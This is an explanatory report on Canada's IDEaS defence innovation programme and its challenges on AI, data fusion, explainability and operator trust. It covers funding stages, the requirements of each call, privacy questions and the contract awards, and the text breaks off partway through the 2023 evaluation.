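# Canada's IDEaS defence challenges on artificial intelligence, explainability and data analytics

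## What IDEaS is and how its AI challenges work

Innovation for Defence Excellence and Security (IDEaS) is a programme of Canada's Department of National Defence. It publishes military problems as open "challenges" and pays firms, universities and individuals to work on them. The problems come from the department and the Canadian Armed Forces (together DND/CAF), which would also use any solutions that work. They range from minefield breaching to post-traumatic stress, and many call for artificial intelligence to merge sensor feeds, flag threats, forecast conflict or help an operator decide. All amounts are in Canadian dollars.

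### Origin, budget and place in government

The government announced IDEaS in June 2017 as part of a new defence policy, *Strong, Secure, Engaged*. Defence Minister Harjit Sajjan launched it on 9 April 2018 with a commitment of $1.6 billion (Department of National Defence, *National Defence launches IDEaS Program to solve Defence and Security challenges*, 2018). The money is to last about 20 years, until 2037, and the programme responds to initiative 105 of the policy (Department of National Defence, *Evaluation of the IDEaS Program*, 2023). A first call for proposals opened on launch day with 16 challenges (Department of National Defence, *Government of Canada calls on innovative thinkers*, 2018). Artificial intelligence was among the subjects from the start, along with surveillance, cyber tools and space (The Canadian Press, *Defence Proposals Sought To Provide More Protection And Security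 For Canadians*, 2018).

The $1.6 billion is a commitment, and actual spending has run somewhat below the $80 million a year it would average over 20 years. The Department of National Defence's *2023-2024 IDEaS Annual Report* puts total investment from the launch to March 2024 at $387.2 million, which works out at about $65 million a year. The department's explainer, *How IDEaS works*, now gives the 20-year figure as "over $1 billion" and doesn't explain the change. Spending may still grow. *IDEaS Marketplace 2026* (Ouandji, 2026), a report from inside the programme, put the annual budget at $65 million and rising toward $200 million. The increase is meant to fund continental air defence modernisation, a space launch capability and secure research hubs, so it is unclear how much will reach AI work.

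Defence Research and Development Canada (DRDC), the department's science organisation, manages IDEaS. DRDC also houses the joint program office of a newer body, the Bureau of Research, Engineering and Advanced Leadership in Innovation and Science (BOREALIS), whose job is to get new technology to the forces faster and align the many federal innovation programmes. IDEaS remains a separate programme, and the Government of Canada's *Bureau of Research, Engineering and Advanced Leadership in Innovation and Science (BOREALIS)* lists it as one. BOREALIS leads a roughly $50 million call for secure research hubs, which IDEaS delivers under the terms of the Department of National Defence's *From innovation to operational advantage*. In August 2026 the department was still issuing new challenges under the IDEaS name, including *Counter uncrewed aerial systems (urban) sandbox 2027* (2026).

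### The five elements

IDEaS has five channels for its money, which it calls elements:

- Competitive Projects pays for technology development in stages, by contract.
- Innovation Networks funds "micro-nets", research teams drawn from at least three organisations.
- Contests set rival proposals against each other, often over several rounds, with grants for those that advance.
- Sandboxes bring innovators to a military base or research centre to show their products to defence experts, sometimes for a prize.
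- Test Drives put a nearly finished product in the hands of a military unit, which tries it in real conditions.

The Department of National Defence launched Innovation Networks, the second element of IDEaS, on 28 May 2018 (*Innovation for Defence Excellence and Security (IDEaS) Program launches Innovation Networks*, 2018). Competitive Projects, Sandboxes and Test Drives use contracts, under which the government buys a piece of work, while Contests and Innovation Networks use grants and contributions, which support research without buying a product. For instance, a micro-net in a 2026 call on trust in autonomous systems keeps the intellectual property it creates, though Canada may require a royalty-free licence to use it for government purposes.

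### From a military problem to a trial

One example is the Department of National Defence's air defence challenge, *Best of both worlds*. NORAD, the joint command through which the United States and Canada monitor the continent's airspace, depends on operators who take in data from many sources and must quickly decide what matters. *Best of both worlds* says that there can be more data than even the most experienced operator can handle, and that some sources are new or partly unreliable. AI aids could take on some of the work, but only if operators had good reason to trust them.

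Such a problem comes from a sponsor, which the programme calls a "client". The client may be a branch of the forces, such as the Navy or the Air Force, or an outside partner such as the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Clients submit problems, and DRDC decides which ones go to IDEaS. IDEaS staff do not develop the problems themselves. Programme managers told the Department of National Defence's evaluators that this was their greatest obstacle to putting out the most relevant challenges.

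IDEaS then publishes a challenge statement, which sets out the background, the funding, the "essential outcomes" that every proposal must deliver and the "desired outcomes" that DND/CAF would also like. For the NORAD problem, the essential outcome was trustworthy tools for training operators or reviewing decisions afterwards. This was narrower than the background might suggest, as DND/CAF did not ask for a system to run live air defence. Almost anyone in Canada can apply to a Competitive Projects call, including individuals, universities, companies and municipal governments, but federal and provincial crown corporations cannot.

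The next step is assessment, and the most detailed public account of it for an AI subject is in the Department of National Defence's *Cognition and trust*, a micro-net call that closed in June 2026. Micro-nets are a different element of IDEaS, so the details may not apply to every contract. Subject-matter experts chosen by IDEaS first score each proposal against mandatory and point-rated criteria, using only what the applicant wrote. Proposals that pass enter a pool, from which DND/CAF select on broader grounds, such as whether the work duplicates something Canada already has under way, or whether the chosen projects together cover different methods and military settings. They may select several proposals, one or none, and applicants cannot appeal.

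In the NORAD challenge, a successful applicant could receive up to $200,000 for up to six months. One recipient was Calian, a Canadian technology company. According to Calian (2024), this first part was meant to test whether pairing operators with AI was viable in a headquarters overloaded with data from many sources. A separate summary, Calian's *Human-autonomy teaming*, describes measuring human performance alongside automated systems that used AI and voice recognition. Both documents are Calian's descriptions of its own work.

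If DND/CAF judged the first result promising, the innovator could receive a follow-on contract of up to $1 million for up to a year. During the work, a defence expert assigned to the project, called an "integrator", liaises between the innovator and the department, and the innovator reports at set milestones.

After that, a project can move to another element, where it is assessed separately. The most demanding element is the Test Drive. The military client runs the test and supplies personnel and equipment, while IDEaS pays for the contract with the innovator. By March 2024, IDEaS had received 13 requests for Test Drives and approved four, none of them for NORAD command and control. A Test Drive does not oblige the forces to buy anything, and purchase is a further step. Ouandji reported in June 2026 that Ecopia, an AI mapping company, had reached that step by signing a contract to bring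 its software into operational use.

### The funding stages, old and new

Competitive Projects divides development into three components. Which one a proposal enters now depends on its technology readiness level (TRL), which runs from 1 (a basic principle has been observed) to 9 (the product has been proven in use). The current ceilings come from the Department of National Defence's *Competitive Projects*, and the old ones from the NORAD challenge.

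| Component | Readiness at entry (present rule) | Longest duration (present rule) | Old ceiling | Present ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | TRL 1–3 | 6 months | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| 1b | TRL 4–5 | 12 months | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| 2 | TRL 6–9 | No general limit given | Not part of the advertised $1.2 million | $5 million |

The funding ceiling rose in the 2024–25 financial year. The Department of National Defence's *2024-2025 IDEaS Annual Report* presents this as an increase from $1.2 million to $6.75 million, more than fivefold. That comparison overstates the change because the old total covered only the first two stages, while the new one also includes the third, Component 2. Component 2 already existed under the old scheme, and several projects had moved into it in 2023–24. The ceiling for the first two stages alone rose from $1.2 million to $1.75 million, or about 46%.

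The choice of entry point may be the more useful change for a company with a mature product. Under the NORAD challenge, everyone began with the small first contract. The Department of National Defence's *Multi-modal AI for advanced situational decisions*, a 2026 challenge on combining battlefield data, is open at all three stages. The official tender notice, CanadaBuys' *Multi-modal AI for Advanced Situational Decisions*, invites proposals from TRL 1 to 9. A firm with a working prototype can apply directly for up to $5 million, while one with only an idea still starts with a six-month, $250,000 contract.

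### Terms that recur in the calls

Data fusion combines data from several sensors or sources into one picture. Suppose a radar and a camera both pick up something over a harbour. A fusion system has to line up the two records in time and place, work out whether they show the same object, and settle any disagreement between them. The operator then sees one dot on a screen, which is convenient but can hide a fault in one of the sensors. Fusion can also mix material that the law or a secrecy rule keeps apart, which is the problem behind the Department of National Defence's *Reliable AI sensor fusion for real world missions*.

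Explainability is how far a user can see why a system gave a particular output. A researcher might explain a classification by tracing which internal features of the model led to it. DND/CAF often have something more modest in mind. The Department of National Defence's *Turning urban data into real-time insight through AI* describes an explainable alert as one that lets the operator understand what the system detected, which sources contributed and how confident the assessment is. A system could meet that description even if its inner workings remained opaque.

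In human-autonomy teaming, people and partly autonomous systems share a task, and each can act on the other's output. An example is an aid that ranks radar tracks by urgency and re-ranks them when the operator dismisses one as a civilian airliner. The term does not cover a screen that only displays the tracks.

Trust calibration means matching an operator's reliance on a system to its reliability. Operators can rely on a system too much or too little. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, describe the aim as avoiding both distrust and over-trust; DND/CAF write of "misuse or disuse".

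In an invented example, an aid labels 100 radar tracks as threat or no threat and gets 80 right. The operator can accept or overrule each label, and since there are only two labels, overruling a wrong one produces the right decision. One operator accepts 76 of the right labels and overrules 5 of the 20 wrong ones, making 76 + 5 = 81 correct decisions, one more than accepting every label would give. A second operator, using the same aid, accepts the same 76 right labels but overrules 15 of the wrong ones, making 76 + 15 = 91 correct decisions.

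The second operator does well because of knowing *which* labels to doubt. The aid is right about 80 per cent of the time, so someone who accepted 80 of 100 labels at random would on average accept 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. Including the 4 wrong labels rejected, that makes only 68 correct decisions. A confidence score or an explanation might show the operator which labels to doubt, if it is accurate and the operator has time to read it. This arithmetic also counts all errors equally, but in air defence, missing a missile is far worse than a false alarm over a flock of geese.

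### The AI and data challenges by date

"AI challenge" is this report's own grouping; IDEaS sorts its challenges by element. The table covers challenges that centre on AI, on data analysis for decisions, or on people's reliance on autonomous systems. Which challenges qualify is a matter of judgement. The table leaves out a November 2024 NORAD contest, for example, in which autonomous systems were one of five subjects, alongside quantum technology and Arctic mobility. The programme's own descriptions are looser still. The head of DRDC wrote that the programme's work in 2024–25 had centred on AI, although the three Competitive Projects challenges launched that year concerned mobile networks, satellite links and the identification of biological agents.

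Two of the dates are estimates. The Department of National Defence's *Autonomous Systems for Defence and Security* gives no launch year, but the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* lists one of its projects as ending in December 2023. The NORAD challenge is also undated. Calian had described its work on the challenge by July 2024, and IDEaS opened no new Competitive Projects call between April 2023 and March 2024, so the challenge probably began before April 2023.

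| Challenge | Year | Element | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call for proposals (16 challenges, AI among the subjects) | April 2018 | Competitive Projects | Various, including surveillance, cyber tools and space |
| Autonomous Systems for Defence and Security: Trust and Barriers to Adoption | Before 2024 | Innovation Networks | Why people do or do not trust and adopt autonomous systems |
| Best of both worlds: Human autonomy teaming for effective decision making | Probably before April 2023 | Competitive Projects | AI aids for NORAD training and after-action review |
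| Lighting the Path with AI | Reported in 2024–25 | Innovation Networks | Data analysis and decision support for first responders |
| Fast Forward: Forecasting Global Emerging Threats | October 2024 | Contests | Forecasting instability and conflict |
| Multi-modal AI for advanced situational decisions | April 2026 | Competitive Projects | Fusing text, imagery, signals and other data |
| Cognition and trust: Real-time dynamic calibration for human-autonomy teams | 2026 (closed in June) | Innovation Networks | Measuring and adjusting operators' trust in real time |
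| Turning urban data into real-time insight through AI | June 2026 | Competitive Projects | Detecting anomalies through existing city sensors |
| Reliable AI sensor fusion for real world missions | June 2026 | Competitive Projects | Enforcing secrecy and legal rules during data fusion |

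## What the calls asked AI systems to do

IDEaS calls tend to open with an ambition and then list outcomes, and the two often differ. Bidders must cover every essential outcome but can ignore an adjective in the opening paragraph, so where DND/CAF placed a requirement is better evidence of what they wanted than how enthusiastically they described it. In eight calls on data fusion, trust and rule compliance, DND/CAF often referred to explainable or trustworthy AI but never set a measurable test of a good explanation or of an operator's trust.

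### Fusion and decision support

Two of the fusion calls have the old $1.2 million ceiling, so they predate the 2024–25 increase. The Department of National Defence's *Worth a Thousand Sources* was about operators responsible for continental defence, who have to combine tracks, flight plans and other data into one picture. The sources are far apart and the links between them are intermittent. The department and the Canadian Armed Forces wanted software that could decide, as conditions changed, how much to process at each sensor site and how much at a central node, what to send between them, and which algorithm to use. The resulting common picture had to be "free of conflicts and over-confidence".

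Data fusion can easily understate the error in the combined picture. Suppose a radar locates an aircraft with a typical error of 2 km and sends the report to two stations, which each forward an estimate to headquarters. If headquarters averages the two estimates as though they were independent, it will divide the error by √2 and get about 1.4 km. But both estimates came from one radar, so the real error is still 2 km. The system has to track where each estimate came from or combine them more cautiously.

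One could test this property by taking all the areas where the system was 90 per cent confident of finding an aircraft and counting how often the aircraft was there. But DND/CAF set no pass mark for such a test. They also placed human factors outside the scope of the call, so bidders did not have to show that operators would understand the picture or know when to doubt it.

The Department of National Defence's *Making Data Make Sense* was looser still, listing only desired outcomes, most of them about speed and sharing. It asked for data from all types of sensors, particularly cyber, air and space, to be fused in a single command system for joint commanders, who direct air, land, sea and other forces together. The nearest DND/CAF came to requesting human control was asking for tools to help analysts vet incoming data.

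By April 2026 the vocabulary had changed. In *Multi-modal AI for advanced situational decisions*, the Department of National Defence sought "real-time, explainable, and policy-aware situational awareness" from text reports, imagery, video, audio, radio signals and sensor readings. The users might be a naval task group or soldiers with wearable computers. But the only essential outcome was a model that fused at least two types of data and produced outputs such as classifications or detections. Explainable outputs, mentioned in the second half of a point about scalable architecture, were only a desired outcome, as were confidence scores and a record of where data came from.

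So a bidder could satisfy the mandatory part with a model that combines drone video and text reports and labels a vehicle hostile without giving a reason, though such a proposal might well lose to a better one. The missing explanation matters because one suggested use is "dynamic targeting", which means striking targets that come up during an operation. DND/CAF also wanted to move from fixed fusion rules to relationships that the AI learns from data, and learned relationships are usually harder to explain.

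The call lists the Arctic as one of five examples and does not require bidders to use satellite data. SpaceQ, a Canadian space-industry outlet, reported that DND/CAF were seeking explainable outputs, but it went beyond the call's text by presenting Arctic surveillance from satellites as a primary application.

The other 2026 fusion call, *Turning urban data into real-time insight through AI*, has stricter requirements. The Department of National Defence proposed to take data that Canadian cities already collect from cameras, microphones, air-quality monitors, vibration sensors and wireless access points, and search it for drones, unusual movements of vehicles or people, and other anomalies. Every system must combine at least two sources, work in real time and issue alerts, scores or flags for an operator to review. Explanations for the alerts are again desired but not required.

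How well mandatory review works as a safeguard depends on the number of alerts. In a hypothetical city, a system checks 100,000 movements a day, of which 10 are real threats. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, the operator gets about 1,000 false alerts, which would take nearly 17 hours to review at a minute each. DND/CAF set no limit on false alarms, and a bidder may leave out the explanation, which operators would need most when they are this busy.

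### From encouraging trust to measuring it

The first micro-net call on trust, *Autonomous Systems for Defence and Security*, focused mainly on how to gain it. The Department of National Defence invited research on how to build trust in autonomous systems, among the general public as well as soldiers, and increase their uptake. The department "deliberately" left the subject broad and did not specify inputs, a user or a system output. Teams could study human-machine teaming, reliability in harsh conditions or how to fit autonomous systems into existing organisations.

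The call did not set a measure of trust. Its expected outputs were publications, conference papers and trained researchers. Part of the list seems to have come from a different call, since it refers to "advanced and emerging materials" and to staff trained in materials science.

The intended user in *Best of both worlds* was the NORAD operator faced with too much data. The Department of National Defence required timely responses and "trusted and verifiable AI decisions" as part of the essential outcome, but it did not define "verifiable". Its desired outcomes included support for operators who test, evaluate and audit decisions made with AI.

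The restriction to training and after-action analysis may have made trust easier to study. In a simulated attack, the instructors know which tracks are hostile, so they can check whether an operator was right to accept the aid's advice. In a real attack, people may not find out which tracks were hostile until it is too late, if at all.

The Department of National Defence's *Cognition and trust* (2026) offered university-led teams up to $1 million each, to March 2028, for ways to assess and adjust trust while people work with autonomous systems. The call centred on a "dynamic trust management system" that "measures, maintains, repairs, and calibrates trust" in real time. Each team would choose which signs of trust to measure, and military operators would use the system in settings from reconnaissance to disaster relief.

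In a hypothetical case, an aid that identifies radar tracks is right 90 per cent of the time, and its operator accepts 90 per cent of its labels. An adversary then jams the radar and the aid's accuracy falls to 50 per cent, but the operator still accepts 90 per cent. The trust system should detect the gap and warn the operator. When the jamming stops, the operator may have become wary and accept only 40 per cent, so the system now has to show that the aid is accurate again. DND/CAF had come to see too much trust as a danger as well as too little, which is a change from the first call.

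This could go wrong if the measure is poorly chosen. Comparing the share of labels an operator accepts with the aid's accuracy is simple, but a bad operator can pass that test, as would the person in the earlier radar example who accepted labels at random. A better measure would test whether the operator doubts the labels that are wrong, which requires someone to know which ones those are.

DND/CAF asked for trust frameworks that are "fully independent" of the autonomous systems they monitor. The reason was sovereignty, so that Canada would not have to rely on a foreign supplier to say how far its product can be trusted. This requirement makes the task harder because an outside monitor has to work out a system's reliability with little information from the system itself, possibly during an attack.

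The call leaves all of this to the applicants. Defining and quantifying trust is one of three suggested research areas, and a team may choose another. DND/CAF only "encouraged" teams to include the real-time system in their proposals. Testing is compulsory, but a software simulation is enough. Assessors score proposals on ten criteria, including novelty, collaboration, work plan and Gender-Based Analysis Plus, the federal method for checking how a project affects different groups of people. No criterion specifically covers whether the chosen measure of trust is valid, although assessors could raise that under scientific quality.

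DND/CAF will not provide the teams with facilities, information or any staff beyond one adviser, so a team that wants to test its system on serving operators will have to find them another way. DND/CAF expected to spend about $4 million, enough for four projects at the maximum funding, and to start them around September 2026, which leaves about 19 months for the work.

### The Fusion Compliance Engine

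*Reliable AI sensor fusion for real world missions* (2026) concerns whether a fusion system can be trusted to follow the rules about who may see what. When a system combines data from drones, radar, cameras and signals receivers, one mistake can expose a secret source. Staff now guard against this with manual reviews and checklists, which are too slow for AI-driven fusion. The Department of National Defence wants a "Fusion Compliance Engine", a software layer between the sensors and the fusion software that tags, filters and routes data according to written rules. Its users would be the operators of the fusion system and the people who later review or accredit it.

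At a minimum, the engine has to handle two types of sensor and information with markings up to Protected B, a Canadian marking for sensitive material, such as personal records, that falls outside national-security classifications like Secret. The following example is invented and stays at this minimum.

1. A harbour radar reports a boat at 14:02, and a drone films the same boat with two people on deck. The engine tags each record with its sensor, time, network of origin and marking. The radar report is Unclassified, while the video is Protected B because it shows identifiable people.
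2. The fusion software merges the records into one track with a position, a speed and an image. By the rules in force, a merged record takes the higher of the two markings, so the track is Protected B.
3. An operator tries to send the track to the port authority. A release rule bars Protected B material from the port authority's network unless a release officer approves.
4. The engine blocks the merged track and sends only the radar position. It logs the rule, the action and the time.
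5. The operator's screen shows the reason: "Image withheld: Protected B video. Position sent."
6. One of the two people falls overboard, and rescuers need the image. The release officer overrides the block, and the engine logs the officer's name, the time, the justification and what it released.

The tags, the automatic block and the log are essential outcomes, while the readable reason and the override are only desired. A bidder could therefore deliver an engine without either of the desired features, and the operator would have to find the log entry, or someone who could change the rule, while the rescuers waited.

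This call is the easiest of the eight to check. A tester could feed in a thousand labelled records and count how many came out with complete tags and the right action. However, DND/CAF gave no pass mark and no figure for acceptable delay, saying only that delay must not degrade tactical decisions.

A complete log can also record a wrong decision. If the drone's video were wrongly labelled Unclassified, the engine would release it and log the release accurately. Two harmless records may also become sensitive in combination, for instance when a patrol boat's position and a fuel delivery schedule together reveal its route. A rule based only on the higher marking would miss this. AI might be suited to spotting such combinations, but DND/CAF do not say which part of the engine should use AI and which should follow fixed rules.

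Giving reasons can also disclose secret information. If the second sensor had been a secret signals receiver, telling the operator why the engine blocked the track could have revealed that the receiver existed. The engine would need to give different reasons to different readers, which the call does not discuss.

### Explanation, audit and override compared

| Call | Explanation | Audit | Human review or override |
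|---|---|---|---|
| Worth a Thousand Sources | None; human factors out of scope | None | None |
| Making Data Make Sense | None | None | Help for analysts vetting data (desired) |
| Multi-modal AI | Desired | Record of data origins (desired) | None |
| Turning urban data into real-time insight | Desired | None | Operator review of alerts (essential) |
| Autonomous Systems for Defence and Security | None | None | None |
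| Best of both worlds | "Verifiable" decisions (essential) | Desired | None |
| Cognition and trust | Optional research area | None | None |
| Reliable AI sensor fusion | Readable reasons (desired) | Essential | Override (desired) |

DND/CAF did not ask for explanations in the older fusion calls. By 2026 they regularly listed explanation as desirable, but they still did not require it. They were more willing to require an audit trail, at least where their own secrets were at stake. An explanation helps the operator make a decision at the time, while an audit trail helps an investigator afterwards.

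Other policies apply to anything DND/CAF put into service, so an empty cell doesn't mean that they would accept a system nobody could stop. The Department of National Defence's *Foreword from the Deputy Minister and the Chief of the Defence Staff*, which introduces the defence AI strategy, commits both organisations to meeting public expectations of "safe, responsible, and ethical implementation". The multi-modal and compliance calls cite that strategy, but the urban-data call, which affects civilians most directly, does not.

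### Privacy and law in the urban-data call

DND/CAF described the urban-data idea as "turning every city into a sensor grid", with uses from summit security to the protection of water plants. They made it essential that any system processing civilian data meet the applicable Canadian legal, privacy and data-protection requirements, but "the offeror is responsible for determining which are applicable". The call names no statute, sets no time limit on keeping the data and does not restrict the identification of individuals. It also does not require a city's consent, although it mentions municipal data-sharing frameworks as one reason for wanting a Canadian product.

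A company should know the law that governs its own product, so leaving the legal analysis to the bidder is partly reasonable, but a company cannot settle whether the military may collect this information. The National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) dealt with a related question in 2020. DND/CAF had asserted that the government could one day authorise them to direct defence intelligence activities at Canadians under the Crown prerogative, the executive's residual power to act without a statute. The committee did not find this reasonable and pointed to the strong protections in Canadian law against unreasonable search. Whether urban sensing would count as defence intelligence depends on its use, and the call covers uses as different as detecting a drone over a power station and tracking "unusual … pedestrian patterns".

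The urban-data call itself appears to have drawn no published criticism. The closest evidence comes from a review of the military's online intelligence work between February 2022 and February 2025. According to The Canadian Press' *Spy watchdog flags privacy risk from military’s online intelligence activities* (2026), the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency found that the military had legal authority to collect publicly available information but did not systematically record how each collection related to an approved operation. The agency also found that the military's records did not show that collecting information about Canadians was necessary, and that the military had failed to evaluate 15 data providers that specialise in information about individuals. A defence spokesperson said the department and the forces were reviewing the findings.

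The findings about web pages do not apply directly to city sensors, but the weakness in record-keeping is still relevant because the urban-data call has no audit requirement. In the same month, DND/CAF made detailed logs mandatory for the compliance engine, whose main purpose is to protect classified information. DND/CAF hope the engine will become a building block for every future fusion system. In principle, it could also enforce privacy rules, but neither call requires bidders to connect the two projects.

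Federal security advice on connected cities is more demanding than the urban-data call. The Government of Canada's *Smart Cities and National Security* recommends building data governance into every phase of a project and engaging citizens early about privacy. It also warns that foreign states could use Canadian data to train military AI, and that attackers could access city systems through insiders or compromised equipment. The call lists the ability to cope with degraded or offline sensors as desirable, but does not mention sensor tampering.

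Privacy International's *Blurring the Line* objects more broadly that military technology is spreading into everyday life and enabling continuous monitoring. This objection would apply even to a system that met every legal requirement. A supporter of the call could answer that the cameras are already there and that drones over cities are a real threat. The strength of that answer would depend largely on whether the system watched for drones or for people, which the call leaves to the bidder.

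### From a call to a working system

A call text records what DND/CAF wanted when they published it, but it cannot show that anyone built it. In all three Competitive Projects calls of 2026, DND/CAF state that they are hosting them "to observe advancements in AI technology". In the tender notice for the compliance engine, DND allowed for several contracts but did not commit Canada to spending the full amount. IDEaS then extended the deadline for bids on the compliance and urban-data calls to 21 July 2026, Canadian Defence Review reported.

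DND/CAF will supply no data for these two calls, not even synthetic data, so each bidder has to find or generate its own. Even a finished prototype might prove little at first, because a system that works on its maker's data may fail on a military feed. The multi-modal call has the most confident wording of the three, stating that solutions "will be integrated" into the forces' surveillance and command systems. DND/CAF published that before any bidder had sent in a proposal, and the Department of National Defence's tender notice gave an estimated contract period of six months.

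## Who received contracts, and what the official evaluation found

The AI calls of 2026 are too recent to show who can deliver, but the first call, in 2018, has a longer record. The department signed 160 contracts under that call, worth $26.8 million, or an average of about $167,500, according to Mann (2019), in *Defence finalizes 160 contracts for its Competitive Projects innovation program*. SpaceQ reported over 600 proposals, so roughly one in four won a contract.

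SDQuébec's *See what IDEaS has been up to!* (2020) reported that over 30 projects had signed second-stage contracts by December 2019. The Department of National Defence's *Récipiendaires d'IDEeS* eventually listed 70, or 44 per cent of the original 160. The department set up the stages partly to allow "quick termination if warranted", so the drop is not in itself a sign of failure.

### The first call: social media, video and object detection

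In *Making Sense of the Chatter*, the Department of National Defence sought help for intelligence analysts who had more social media data than they could work through. Three projects reached the second stage, each with a contract of just under $1 million. Uncharted Software proposed to trace mass manipulation on social media. MDA, a space and defence company, worked on selecting messages and assessing their credibility. Nexalogy worked on automatic reporting.

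Ryan's *Innovation for Defence Excellence & Security* (2019) reported a $945,000 award to Datametrex AI for a social media monitoring platform, the same amount as Nexalogy's award. The two names almost certainly refer to one project, which had already received $199,000. In February 2022, Uncharted and Nexalogy each won a follow-on award of $2.6 million, according to *IDEaS Keeps Rolling*, a notice from the industry association CMISA. That brought the Nexalogy project's total to about $3.7 million. MDA's project was not among the follow-on awards, and the notice does not explain the choice.

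"What is in that full motion video?" concerned continuous footage, such as a drone feed. Again, three projects reached the second stage: C-CORE's tools for tracking items of interest, MDA's Panoptes, designed to detect unusual behaviour, and TerraSense's multi-sensor tracker, which later reached a field test. York University won a first contract for tracking several objects in real time but does not appear on the second-stage list.

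"Detection and classification of objects of interest" had six second-stage projects, from Accenture, Thales, Xtract Technologies, Ecopia, CS Communication and Systems, and SB Technologies. They included Thales's "digital crew", an AI aid for people in vehicles, and a sensor platform using quantum technology. Xtract won a further $1.1 million in 2022 for object monitoring with deep learning, and Ecopia advanced to a field test.

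Of the 12 projects that reached the second stage in these three challenges, at least five received more money afterwards. Sapper Labs followed a similar path under a separate cyber challenge, receiving $200,000, then $1 million, and then $7.5 million for a Test Drive, according to the Department of National Defence's *Innovation for Defence Excellence and Security program invests in identifying malicious actors* (2023). Repeated funding is fair evidence that DND/CAF remained interested, but much weaker evidence that the tools were accurate, and the award lists contain no test results.

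Some projects elsewhere in the first call came closer to human-autonomy teaming. General Dynamics Land Systems received $977,495 to study the limits of human and automated control of multiple robots, and Thales received $938,307 for a "gaze-aware" system to support people doing surveillance. No project title on the second-stage list mentions explainability, though the titles may not cover everything the teams did.

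### The second call: who went on

The second call drew 168 proposals for nine challenges. The Department of National Defence's *IDEaS Recipients* lists 47 first-stage projects, and the department's *IDEaS 2b Project Recipients* lists 19 that continued.

| Challenge | First stage | Second stage | Who went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding cyber intent | 8 | 2 | Thales Canada; University of Waterloo |
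| Verification of full motion video integrity | 9 | 3 | MDA; Beyond Aerospace; C-CORE |
| Detecting and responding to hostile information activities | 8 | 1 | Mercur IT Solutions |
| The six other challenges | 22 | 13 | Various |
| Total | 47 | 19 | |

In the three challenges on cyber intent, video and hostile information, only 6 of 25 projects (24 per cent) went on, against 59 per cent in the other six challenges. But the number that went on per challenge was nearly the same, 2.0 against 2.2. DND/CAF may have had only enough money or staff to continue about two projects per challenge, in which case a team's chances depended heavily on how many rivals it had. With so few challenges this is only a guess, but it is a reason not to treat the 24 per cent as a judgment of AI.

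Thales's cyber project, Honeybird, was a gateway to an AI-powered "honeypot", a decoy system that lures attackers. What an intruder looks for inside a decoy can reveal the purpose of the attack, which is hard to infer from a blocked login. McGill University had proposed to infer the intent of malicious software from its code but did not receive a second contract.

The video projects took at least two approaches to detecting tampering. Thales and the University of British Columbia each proposed to use blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. Such a system can store a digital fingerprint of each video when it arrives. If someone later changes a frame, the fingerprint no longer matches. This works only if the video was genuine when the system stored its fingerprint. MDA proposed a "deepfake-resistant" forensic platform, which would analyse the footage for signs of manipulation. Forensic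 analysis can be used on a video of unknown origin, but forgers can learn to avoid leaving the traces it detects. MDA received a second contract, worth $1,149,900, while neither blockchain project received a second contract.

Mercur's Dark Crawler was the only project on hostile information to continue, receiving $1,005,296 after a first contract of $189,699. A crawler follows links and collects the pages it finds. Mercur proposed to analyze the text with machine learning and sentiment analysis, which scores wording as positive or negative. Sentiment alone cannot establish hostile intent, because a furious post about the army may come from an ordinary citizen and a cheerful one from a foreign campaign. An analyst would therefore need to know why the system had flagged a post, but the award lists do not show whether Mercur's tool could explain this.

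One amount in the first-stage list is probably wrong. The department lists $974,510 for Xtract's video project, in a round where contracts were limited to $230,000 ($200,000 plus 15 per cent tax). Xtract's second-stage contract from the first call, for "smart recruiting", was also $974,510, so someone probably copied the figure. The error would inflate the total for the nine video projects from about $2.0 million to $2.76 million. Five other amounts below the ceiling appear twice in the list, to the cent, and three of those pairs involve different recipients. Some may be coincidences, but the list is more reliable for counting projects than for calculating total spending. The department states that the official contract disclosures take precedence.

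### Awards under the later AI calls

Contracts from later calls are much harder to match to a challenge. In stored copies of the call pages, the results tables have headings but no entries, and the federal contract notices name the call but not the challenge.

*Worth a Thousand Sources*, the 2021 call on continental surveillance, appears to have no public award notice. The best match for *Making Data Make Sense* is a second-stage award announced by Larus Technologies, an Ottawa software company. The award's description, "real-time data analysis for rapid decision making", repeats the challenge's subtitle. The project, DARTMODE, was to select the data relevant to a commander's decision, learn patterns of interest and prompt the user when they recurred. Larus gave cross-border smuggling as one use and 2023 as the completion date, but published no measure of how often the prompts were right.

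Larus Technologies also announced a second-stage award for MAABI, which models how an adversary behaves, but did not name the challenge. Vanguard's *DND backs AI decision advantage with $8.3M award to Larus Technologies* reported that the project later won an $8.3 million Test Drive contract after exercises led by operators. MAABI looks for patterns in sensor feeds, maps and past activity, runs rapid war games and ranks possible courses of action. Invest Ottawa, the city's economic development agency, said the Canadian Army would use it in training exercises.

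A ranking is a more demanding test of explainability than an alert. Suppose MAABI ranks a river crossing first and a road advance second. A commander would want to know whether that order depends on solid evidence about the enemy or on one old report. If it depends on the old report, it might be worth sending a drone to check. Vanguard lists operators' trust and sensor data quality as open questions, and neither account gives results from the earlier exercises.

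The Department of National Defence's *Annual Report* for 2022–23 confirms that *Best of both worlds*, the NORAD challenge, opened that financial year. Calian's own account is still the clearest evidence of who received money under it. The University of Calgary's *Innovation for Defence Excellence and Security (IDEaS) Program* lists the challenge under the fifth call for proposals. CanadaBuys' *Innovation for Defence Excellence and Security (IDEaS) Program* records a $229,668 contract with Indeo Ideas under the same call, but that call covered subjects as different as Arctic transport and marine mammals, so the contract may be unrelated to AI.

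No award is known under the three Competitive Projects AI challenges of 2026. CanadaBuys lists two contracts under the sixth call, which includes those challenges: $835,639 for Solana Networks from January and $287,500 for Carleton University from February. Both began before the first AI challenge opened in April, so they must be for something else.

### The 2023 evaluation

The Department of National Defence's internal review branch published the first evaluation of IDEaS in March 2023. It covered the financial years 2017–18 to 2021–22 and all kinds of projects, from AI to wound dressings, so its findings are not specific to AI. The evaluators interviewed six innovators and nine programme staff, surveyed military clients and programme analysts, and reviewed documents, programme data and similar schemes in eight countries. They did not examine the procurement process, which limits what they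 could learn about adoption.

The samples were small. Nineteen clients (54 per cent of those reached) and 23 analysts (61 per cent) responded. The six innovators came from a programme with 284 different recipients. IDEaS also identified the clients for the evaluators to invite, which may have favoured people on good terms with it.

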